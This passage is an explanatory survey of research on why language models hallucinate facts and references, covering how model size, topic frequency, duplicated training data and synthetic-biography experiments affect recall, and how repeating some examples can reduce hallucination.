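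Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers checked its reliability. It matched human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements it had failed to confirm a real paper, so the scores are more likely to be too low than too high.

The formula is:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and traces an S-shaped curve. The constants α, β and γ set the effect of model size, the effect of topic frequency and the starting level. Smith and colleagues estimated them at 1.48, 0.46 and −5.19 from 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. These values give the following predictions.

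| Predicted quality | 100 works on the topic | 10,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 40 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 400 billion parameters | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the data. In these fits, quality rises by about 0.22 with ten times the parameters within the Llama family, and by about 0.08 with ten times the literature across families. A straight line averages over the flat and steep parts of the curve, so it understates the effect near the middle. The formula's slopes there are 0.37 and 0.115, a quarter of α and β. A model that scores 0.50 on a topic would score about 0.81 with ten times the parameters, or about 0.61 if the topic had ten times the literature. The literature would have to be about 1,600 times as large to match the effect of a tenfold larger model.

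### Signal and interference

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by treating recall as detecting a signal against background noise. A neural network represents a concept as a vector, a direction in a space with many dimensions. If the network stores more concepts than the space has dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Retrieving one concept then also retrieves a little of the others.

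If a model represents concepts as random directions in a space of N dimensions, two concepts typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 with a million. This overlap causes interference between concepts, and larger models have less of it because they have more dimensions. Repeating a concept in the training data strengthens its signal. The model can recall a concept when its signal exceeds the interference, so smaller models lose the rarest concepts first.

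If signal and interference both change as powers of frequency and model size, the logarithm of their ratio is a sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues say this account motivates the formula but does not prove it. They chose the logistic function because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and they could not measure the signal or the interference in any of the models. Other explanations in which size and repetition both help would predict a similar curve.

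The references from the weakest models suggest that a model falls back on common patterns when the training signal for a specific work is too weak. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B. Eight of that model's nine references on political science were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. These models had learned what references look like without learning many actual ones, much as the small models learned which birthplaces were common before they learned who was born where.

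### How much the formula explains

Across the 384 combinations of 16 models and 24 topics, the formula accounts for 60% of the variance in quality. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. According to the abstract, the share rises to 74–94% within individual model families, but each of those fits covers only three to six models. The fits also appear to use each model's average across topics, which removes much of the variation. When Smith and colleagues averaged this way for all 16 models, size alone accounted for 79%, so most of the apparent gain within families may come from the averaging.

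The number of works on a topic is a weak proxy for how often a fact appears in the training data. Smith and colleagues could not inspect the training corpora, and they acknowledge that a larger literature contains more distinct facts as well as more repetition of each. The models could also choose which papers to list. For education, a model can list the ten best-known papers out of 5.9 million works, but for dropout prevention in rural areas it has to find ten suitable papers from about 32. Some of the difference attributed to frequency may come from having more papers to choose from.

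DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, though their published constants give about 33 trillion. The same caution applies to both figures because, like Kandpal's quadrillion, they come from extending a curve well beyond the models used to fit it.

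Citation counts provide a better test, because they apply to individual papers. If repetition matters, small models should recall mainly the most cited papers, and larger ones should also recall papers with fewer citations. Smith and colleagues found that the median paper Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, the median fell by about 55% for each tenfold increase in size.

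Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, manually checked 100 computer science references generated by GPT-4.1. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with some wrong details, and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). It began to improve markedly at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced references almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because they come from only 100 references and one model. GPT-4.1 reproduced titles and first authors at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers, so a model can name a real paper and still invent part of the reference.

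Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of how often researchers are mentioned. Li tested whether models could identify 345 computer scientists and name something connected with their work. Citation counts and a related measure, the h-index, explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models succeeded. Researchers behind widely used software tended to be recognised by more models than their citations predicted, perhaps because tutorials and blog posts repeat their names.

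### Smaller and larger models from the same developer

Published rates of invented references range from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how researchers ask for the references, according to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). Comparing models within one study avoids most of this variation. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases. In each of two pairs of models from the same generation, the larger model had a smaller share of citations that Naser classed as hallucinated. The rate was 49.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 33.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick, and 23.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and 11.4% for the larger GPT-5 mini.

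Those rates overstate how often the models made up citations. Naser counted a citation as hallucinated if it scored below 80 out of 100 for similarity to a real paper. A model with web search checked 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them to be real. With the threshold at 65, the rates fall to 18.0% and 11.8% for the Llama pair and 17.8% and 9.3% for the GPT-5 pair, so the larger model in each pair still has the lower rate.

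In another way, the rates are too low as a measure of memory, because the totals appear to include papers that the models picked from lists Naser had given them. When the models had to supply references themselves, they hallucinated 55.0% of "seminal" papers and 74.1% of "recent" ones by the stricter threshold. The overall rate was 26.6% in artificial intelligence and language processing, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes these differences to how well the training data cover each kind of paper.

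Two other studies tested the same Llama models. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. They called a response verifiable if its title matched a real paper and its identifier led to that paper.

| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
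|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion |
| Smith and colleagues: average quality | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Naser: hallucinated, threshold of 80 | 49.4% | 33.5% |
| Naser: hallucinated, threshold of 65 | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Topaz and colleagues: verifiable | 2.2% | 36.5% |

Both Llama models use only 17 billion parameters for any one token, so the comparison suggests that factual accuracy depends on a model's total size. But the models probably differ in more than size. Smith's formula predicts that growing from 109 to 400 billion parameters would raise a model's quality from 0.21 to about 0.38, well below Maverick's 0.61. The formula describes dense models and may not apply exactly to these, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that training mattered too. Newer models are also not always more accurate. Naser found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated more citations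 than its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (56.8% against 48.8%).

Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer that supplied models of more than one size, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses still named papers that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes.

Their passages also allowed a test of whether models copy invented references from the corpus. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was a fabrication from a published paper. When models fabricated a reference for these passages, they rarely repeated the published one. Their titles had an average similarity to it of only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers almost never matched. This suggests that models compose new references when they cannot recall a suitable one, rather than repeating fabricated ones from the corpus.

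## Repeated documents in training corpora

A hundred documents that support a fact may all be copies of one news article. The web contains many such copies, and developers usually try to delete all but one before training, a step called deduplication. A model trained on the copies might reproduce the repeated text word for word, become worse at predicting other text, or make more false statements.

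Most experiments on duplicates have measured recitation or prediction. Neither measures hallucination, because a recited sentence can be true, and a model that predicts text slightly less well may still get the same facts right.

### Finding the copies

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four English corpora for nearly identical documents and for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens.

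| Corpus | Contents | Documents with a near-copy | Tokens inside repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 360 million web pages | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 30 million sentences of news commentary | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B | 2.9 million Wikipedia pages | 0.4% | 2.8% |

One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, even though its creators had already tried to remove repeated paragraphs. Many near-copies were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in their cities and dates. The largest group of near-copies in C4 contained 250,933 pages. In the news corpora, many near-copies came from websites that published the same article with slightly different formatting.

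To find exact copies, the researchers joined each corpus into one long sequence and sorted all its endings alphabetically. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts endings that begin with the same letters next to each other, so a program can find that "ana" occurs twice by comparing only neighbours. This is far quicker than comparing every passage with every other.

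To find near-copies, the researchers split each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. If each has 100 different sequences and they share 90, the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82. MinHash estimates this from a short summary of each document. With the researchers' settings, it flags 99.5% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and under 2% at 0.6, so many moderately altered copies stay in the corpus. Most developers remove whole documents, but often only part of a document is repeated, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

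### Reciting the training text

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 and two on deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt, and measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied exactly from the training data. After one pass through the data, the share was 1.93% for the model trained on the original corpus, 0.19% for the one trained without near-copies and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages. After two passes, the figures were 1.57%, 0.26% and 0.17%. Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 6 to 14.

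In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested whether GPT-Neo models, given the start of a training passage, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages that the models completed rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely completed passages that appeared only a few times, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of those that appeared 100 times. The share also rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size.

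Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on the C4 models. Removing repeated passages cut the share recited from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the method missed some slightly different versions.

A model that recites a passage exactly may make fewer errors than one that has only partly memorised it. One prompt was a list of quotations that broke off after "A new idea is first". The largest GPT-Neo model completed the sentence as it appeared in the training text, including the attribution to William James. The next largest began with the same words but changed the ending and credited George Bernard Shaw. A smaller one made up a different sentence and credited Thomas Paine. This is only one example, and the researchers did not count false statements.

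Lee and colleagues treated all copying as undesirable, including quotations that a user might want word for word. They acknowledged that closed-book questions require memorisation, and that deduplication might remove a repeated attribution while leaving the text it belongs to, but they tested neither effect.

### Ten repeats or a thousand

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting new text. Researchers measure this with the test loss, the average penalty for next-word predictions on text not used in training. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 90% of which appeared only once. The other 10% was a small set of text repeated many times. When that set was 0.1% the size of the total and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as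 well as a model half its size.

Repetition damaged the models' ability to copy from the prompt, a different skill from reciting training text, more than it damaged their general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring how well models predicted a paragraph of *Harry Potter* that appeared 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training text was repeated at the most harmful rate, some models copied only as well as models a third of their size, while their general prediction matched that of models at most 15% smaller. A model with this weakness might get names or figures wrong when summarising a document, which would be an intrinsic hallucination, but the researchers did not test for such errors.

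Those models all trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller ones had far more text per parameter. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead increased the amount of text with model size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and again used repeated documents for 10% of the training. They varied only the number of different documents in that 10%.

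For the largest model, the total was about 6.9 billion tokens, so the repeated part was always about 690 million. Repeating 1% of the corpus (69 million tokens) 10 times would fill it, as would repeating 0.01% (690,000 tokens) 1,000 times. An intermediate choice, repeating 4.5 million tokens about 155 times, was the most harmful.

With 10 repeats, the repeated set is large and varied, and no document in it has much extra weight. With 1,000 repeats, the set is so small that a model can memorise it using little of its capacity. After that, it produces almost no penalty and has little further effect on training. The damage probably peaks when the set is large enough to take up much of the model's capacity but is still repeated often enough for the model to memorise it. Hernandez and colleagues proposed this explanation, and in their experiments the damage peaked at about the point where the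 penalty on the repeated text approached zero.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the peak in linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. The peak therefore need not come from anything peculiar to language models. They hid some of the variables that determined the answer, whose effects then looked like random noise. This noise tends to cancel out across different examples, but it is the same in every copy of one example, so the regression can fit it as if it were a real pattern. In their formula, r different examples contribute r times as much noise variance as one example, but r copies of one example contribute r² times as much. If the repeated set is very small, the false patterns affect only a few aspects of the predictions, and the error falls again.

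### A third of the compute

The most harmful number of repeats raised the loss by between 1.0% and 4.2%, depending on the model's size and the length of training. Even a small increase matters because reducing the loss takes a great deal of compute (the calculations done in training). Chudnovsky and colleagues used runs without repeats to estimate how the loss falls as compute increases. Their curve gives a loss of 2.93 for the 344-million-parameter model at full compute and 3.01 at 67% of it, so an increase of under 3% is equivalent to wasting a third of the compute. For the smallest model, the waste was 19%.

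These figures are approximate because the curve is based on only six runs and the researchers trained each combination of settings once. They are more confident that a peak exists than they are about the exact size of its effect.

The most harmful number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest, almost in inverse proportion to model size. Extending that trend gives about 8 repeats at 7 billion parameters and fewer than one at 70 billion, which is impossible, so the trend cannot continue to models of that size. The abstract states that the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but the fitted exponent is 0.93, so it grows slightly more slowly.

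Deliberately repeating good text can still be worthwhile. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated text on mathematics, code, medicine or Wikipedia subjects between one and seven times, and filled the rest of the training with web pages. Repeating the text about five times worked best for mathematics, and fewer times worked best for the other three. The best number rose slightly with model size when larger models were trained on more text.

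This does not contradict the other study, because the two were set up differently. Li and colleagues measured the loss on new text from the repeated subject, and each extra repeat of the mathematics text also raised the share of mathematics in the training data. Chudnovsky and colleagues kept the repeated share at 10% and measured the loss on general web text.

The choice of test text can also hide the benefit of deduplication. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on deduplicated C4 had a higher loss than those trained on regular C4, but the test text came from regular C4, which may have favoured the models trained on it. Lee and colleagues had found that deduplication made prediction worse on test pages with near-copies in the original training data, but not on unique pages.

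### Translations and altered copies

Two documents can give a model much the same information without sharing any wording. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, tested when models treat such documents as copies. They calculated how training on each of 1,000 web texts would change a model's parameters, then did the same for altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German, and copies with missing words or odd capital letters.

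In weaker models, several kinds of altered versions of a document changed the parameters in a direction no more similar to the original's than an unrelated English text did. The directions were consistently more similar in more capable models, so the same corpus may contain less new information for a strong model than for a weak one.

The researchers describe this with a formula for the effective number of documents:

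effective number = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents in training, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the training signal that depends on meaning instead of wording. Suppose a corpus has 10 million documents but only 1 million distinct meanings. It is equivalent to about 5 million independent documents if ρ is 0.1, and about 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5.

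Larger corpora also contain more documents with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues took samples of up to 100 million documents from a deduplicated web corpus and measured how similar each document was to its closest match. Similarity rose slowly as the samples grew to about a million documents, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of synthetic text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

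They could not train models large enough to test how translations affect loss, so they used exact copies as a worst case. Limiting the number of different documents barely affected the smallest models but increasingly harmed the larger ones. Documents that add little to general prediction may still help a model learn facts, as the varied documents in Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments did.

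### Repeated errors in machine translation

Lee's and Carlini's teams measured copying. Hernandez's, Chudnovsky's, Li's and Kazdan's teams measured loss, and Kazdan's also measured the direction of training. None of these experiments counted false statements, though a higher loss could plausibly lead to more factual errors. Under Smith and colleagues' formula for scholarly references, halving a model's size would reduce a quality score of 0.50 to 0.39. But a model damaged by repetition may have the same loss as a smaller model without making as many factual errors.

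In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) measured hallucination in its original sense of output unrelated to the source sentence. They first tested whether models are more prone to hallucinate on memorised training examples. They trained ten models, each on a different random subset of the same 160,000 German-English sentence pairs, and counted a pair as memorised if models trained on it translated it much better than models trained without it.

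They then added a common word to the beginning of each German sentence. The translation changed almost completely for 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but for only 1 of 100 others. When they scored memorisation by counting only translations that matched the reference exactly, the gap shrank to 8 against 4.

The memorised pairs in this experiment were mostly unusual sentences, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A model has to memorise such a pair because no similar pairs can teach it the translation. The result is therefore about unusual sentences, and it does not show that repeating a sentence makes hallucination more likely.

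A second experiment did involve repetition. The researchers added 21,000 wrong translations, about 12% of the total, to the training data in four different patterns. They then tested the models on 21 German sentences.

| Wrong translations added | Output for the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sentences, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations |
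| 21 wrong translations, each paired with 1,000 different sentences | 9 hallucinations, of which 8 were exact copies of a training sentence |
| 21 sentences, each paired with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 outputs that repeated the same phrases |
| 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | The memorised wrong translation every time |

When the same wrong pair appeared 1,000 times, the model memorised the error. When one wrong translation appeared with many different sentences, the model also used it for sentences that were not in its training data. It translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as a football player's remark about a victory. From English to German, the order was partly different, with 3 hallucinations when every wrong translation was different and 2 when the same ones recurred.

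Most of this would not have shown up in BLEU, a standard test of translation quality that measures similarity to a human translation. On ordinary sentences, the models with added errors scored between 33.3 and 34.0, and the clean model scored 33.7.

Errors can also multiply when developers train one model on another's output. Raunak and colleagues used an automatic method to count likely hallucinations and found 41 in the original sentence pairs, 120 in translations by a model trained on clean data and 688 in translations by a model trained on recurring wrong translations.

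All the added translations were wrong, so the experiment shows how repetition changes the effect of false data, but not whether repeating correct sentences would cause hallucination. The test set also had only 21 sentences.

### False answers in general language models

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on questions about fictional entities and mixed in different amounts of wrong data. Accuracy fell faster and confident errors increased faster when the wrong answers were concentrated on a few alternatives than when they were spread out. This suggests that many copies of a document with the same mistake would do more harm than many documents with different mistakes, although the researchers did not test copied documents.

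They also found confident errors when the data contained no wrong answers. For each such error, the training data contained an average of 27 other items with similar questions and identical answers. After they removed question–answer pairs that closely resembled the known errors and retrained the model, its error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%, and confident errors fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers.

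This is weak evidence that deduplication reduces hallucination. The removed items seem to have been separate facts with similar wording, so the errors resemble overshadowing more than the effect of repeated documents. The researchers also chose what to remove by looking at the model's errors, which ordinary deduplication cannot do. They reported no comparison with removing the same number of items at random.

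Deduplication might increase some errors. Suppose 30 websites copied the newsletter that mentions Henrika Solvander's birthplace. Removing the copies would turn a fact the model might have learned into a monofact, a fact that appears only once in the training data. In experiments by Miao and Kearns, deliberate repetition lowered hallucination by up to 40%.

One compromise is to deduplicate a corpus and then repeat some documents on purpose. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a method that considers how many copies a document originally had. This method improved models' performance even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. The results concern general performance and don't show whether the models made fewer false statements.

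A more direct test would be to train the same model with and without duplicates, then ask both versions factual questions. The Pythia models allow an imperfect version of this test, because their developers released one set trained on a corpus called the Pile and another trained on a deduplicated version. Vera Zúñiga (2026) points out in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* that both sets were trained on about 300 billion tokens, although the deduplicated Pile contains only about 207 billion. The models trained on the deduplicated Pile therefore went through it about 1.45 times, which put back some of the repetition that deduplication had removed.

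## Synthetic biographies: how often a fact must be repeated

Nobody can find every sentence in a public corpus that states a given fact, so researchers who want exact counts train models on biographies of invented people. They know every document that gives a person's birthday or employer, and can decide how many times the model reads it. They also know whether the model learned an answer from a biography or from seeing the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, note that a model trained on web text may have learned Abraham Lincoln's birthplace either way.

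### Five versions of one life

The main dataset describes 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. A program chose these details at random and put each into a sentence, using one of about 50 templates. The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then tested them on the other half.

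When each person had a single biography with fixed wording, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly after training on it 540 times. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. A larger model also failed, after 1,350 repetitions. Varying the text helped far more than increasing the model's size or the number of repetitions.

| Text about each person | Correct answers |
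|---|---|
| One biography, sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The training settings stayed the same, so a person with five biographies appeared about as often as before, but each version appeared about a fifth as often.

To see why variety helped, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal state partway through a biography. With one fixed wording, a classifier predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the text reached the words just before it. The model had learned something like "a person born on 2 October 1996 who went to MIT works at Meta", so the name alone was not enough to retrieve the fact. With five shuffled versions, the classifiers could predict nearly every fact before the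 biography stated any. Fixed wording may therefore explain part of the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between completing an original text and answering questions about it.

Only some of the people in the training data need varied biographies. Adding 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled versions each raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their own text had not changed. Ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the model seems to have needed training on documents of the same kind.

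### Two bits per parameter

The amount of knowledge a model can store is also limited. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in a later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*. They counted knowledge in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Identifying one university from a list of 300 takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and all of one person's details take 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities a model gave to the correct names and details to estimate how many bits it had learned.

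Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore hold the details of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 appearances and 2.1 million after 100. Models trained on the same biography 1,000 times stored nearly as many bits as models trained on 1,000 different versions. But the number of bits stored is a poor guide to whether a model can answer questions, because the earlier experiments showed that facts learned from a single wording are almost impossible to retrieve.

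At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. They estimated the total length of these texts at 20.5 billion words and assumed less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) used real facts from the public database Wikidata, and also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size. But according to Li, that paper estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata in 100 passes through the data. The model size needed therefore depends on which facts one includes. Li also cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so 2 bits is not a firm limit.

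### The plateau before recall

A model with spare capacity can learn a fact from far fewer than 1,000 appearances, but it does not learn steadily. Zucchet and colleagues tracked a 44-million-parameter model as it trained on biographies of about 64,000 invented people. They used new combinations of sentences each time and reserved some templates for testing, so that the model could not succeed by reciting. Its performance stalled after it had learned the overall frequencies and before it learned which facts belonged to which person. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports a similar order in another artificial setting, where the model first narrowed its choice to words that could be answers and later learned which one was correct.

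The length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people. One possible reason is that a model has to read several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details belong to that person.

Zucchet and colleagues also examined the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier word influences the next prediction. At first, the model gave little weight to the name and more to phrases such as "was born in", which are enough to predict a common city. Attention to the name grew during the stall. When the researchers restarted training with attention patterns copied from a trained model, the stall disappeared.

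Uneven frequencies also shortened the stall. The researchers made each person's frequency fall as a power of their rank, with an exponent between 0 (everyone equally common) and 1 (Zipf's law). The stall was shortest with exponents of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the thousandth person appears about 1/126 as often as the first. The model probably learns how to look up a name from the people who appear often and can then do the same for everyone else, as happened with Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities. But it then takes longer to learn about the rarest people.

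One way to get both benefits is to begin with a subset of people and then train on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and an average of 16 biographies each, this produced 94.9% accuracy. The same amount of training on only 83,000 people, or about 25 biographies each, produced 97.7% accuracy for those people, but the model learned nothing about the other 45,000.

In a third run, 8,000 people appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000, which works out to about 89 biographies for each of the 8,000 and 11 for each of the others. The model got the facts about the 8,000 right, but only about half of the facts about the others. All these runs used little of the model's capacity. The facts about the 83,000 people required only about 0.1 bits per parameter, which probably explains why 25 appearances were enough.

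### Facts mixed with web text

Real corpora contain many kinds of text besides biographies. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into a billion tokens of text, most of it from educational web pages. Some people appeared once, others twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. Models with about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20% at about 10 appearances to 80% at about 100.

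That range may be too low for ordinary questions, because Lu and Zhang tested recall by giving the model the start of a sentence from one of the training templates, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was correct. But larger models might need fewer appearances of a fact than these very small ones.

Their paper is mainly about training with less precise arithmetic, which takes less computing power. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average next-word penalty on new web text by only about 2%, but a fact had to appear 1.52 times as often for the model to recall it. A developer who watched only the average penalty could miss most of the damage to recall, because rare facts make up so little of the text.

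The share of the corpus that a fact occupies also matters. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), longer training barely helped when biographies were a small part of the mixture. The amount of training needed grew exponentially or faster as their share shrank, whereas halving the share would only have doubled it if the number of appearances were all that mattered. One reason could be that models forget facts between appearances, and *Facts in Stats* describes research that observed such forgetting.

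Allen-Zhu and Li measured a similar effect on capacity. Their baseline models were trained on 100 appearances of each fact and no "junk". When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than the baseline after 100 appearances of each fact, and still 1.3 times less after 1,000. Putting a special token at the start of every useful document reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

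### Confident errors about strangers

A model that has learned about some people can become overconfident about others. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. The best it could do for these people was to reproduce the overall frequency of each answer. If there are 200 equally common universities, for example, it should give each a probability of 0.5%, for a penalty of 5.3. If it instead puts 60% on one wrong university and divides the rest equally, the penalty is 6.2. A penalty above the ideal value therefore shows that the model is overconfident.

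The penalty for people outside the training data rose above the ideal value shortly after the stall ended, just as the model began to recall facts about people in the data. Learning to connect names with details seems to have made the model produce details for any name.

The model was still less confident about people who were absent from its training text than about people who appeared in it, so its probabilities gave some indication that a name was unfamiliar. But the training text consisted entirely of complete biographies, with no examples of how to respond to an unfamiliar name, so the result does not show that a model must make confident errors when it learns facts.

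### Film credits and word pairs

In a paper published in February 2026, Miao and Kearns directly tested the link between monofacts and hallucination. Kalai and Vempala, whose bound they were testing, reviewed the paper.

The researchers began with word-pair models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. The facts were film credits, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To control the monofact rate, the researchers drew the number of times each fact was repeated from a Pareto distribution, in which a few values are very large. They then drew 10,000 credits for training and had each model generate 10,000 more.

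As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false credits rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound is roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration. It allows a share as low as 50% because the models also became less calibrated as the monofact rate rose.

The bound was meant to explain a slightly different kind of error. Suppose the training data list Timothée Chalamet, Zendaya and *Dune: Part Two* in one credit, and Tom Holland, Zendaya and *Spider-Man: No Way Home* in another. A word-pair model chooses what follows "Zendaya" without using the name before it, so it may put Chalamet in the Spider-Man film. The mistake comes from the model's short context, since both credits are in the training data. The samples were also all the same size, so those with a low monofact rate had fewer different films to mix up. Models that used more of the preceding words hallucinated less, but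 the pattern was the same.

Miscalibration in the original bound depends on how common each fact really is, which developers don't know. Miao and Kearns therefore proved a version that uses only the training sample:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − √(D/2) − sampling terms

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the sample. This is easier to calculate but needs a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, 200 probability groups and 99% confidence, the sampling terms come to about 0.15. With a monofact rate of 28%, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate would then be 13% if D is zero, and lower if D is above zero.

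### Repeating 5% of the biographies

Miao and Kearns then tried to lower hallucination by repeating some training examples to make models less calibrated. In the word-pair models, counting about 6% of the examples one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repeating every example equally has no effect, because all the counts grow in proportion and the probabilities stay the same.

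They then fine-tuned four language models on samples of 10,000 invented biographies. They measured hallucination in biographies the models generated freely, and accuracy by how well the models completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because in free generation its own output determines whom the biography is about.

In the best-known experiment, researchers trained T5-Small on data with a monofact rate of 27.65%. They trained it normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each for the remaining third. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

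Miao and Kearns suggest that the repeated examples make the model overconfident about a few facts it has learned well. Probability would then shift to those facts from the uncertain tail, where the model cannot distinguish monofacts from plausible falsehoods. The model would generate statements from the tail less often, so fewer of its statements would be false. Consistent with this explanation, the measured probabilities shifted towards statements in which the model was already confident.

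But the model could improve in this way without learning anything, by stating the repeated facts more often. Five per cent of 10,000 examples is 500, and ten copies of each make 5,000, about a third of the enlarged training set. Suppose half of the statements a model generates freely are false. If a third of its output switches to correct statements from the repeated examples and the rest stays as unreliable as before, the false share falls by a third, from 50% to 33%. Most of a 40% reduction could therefore come from this shift in what the model writes about. Miao and Kearns acknowledge the risk that models will over-produce repeated facts, and compare it to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge constantly after researchers amplified one of its internal features.

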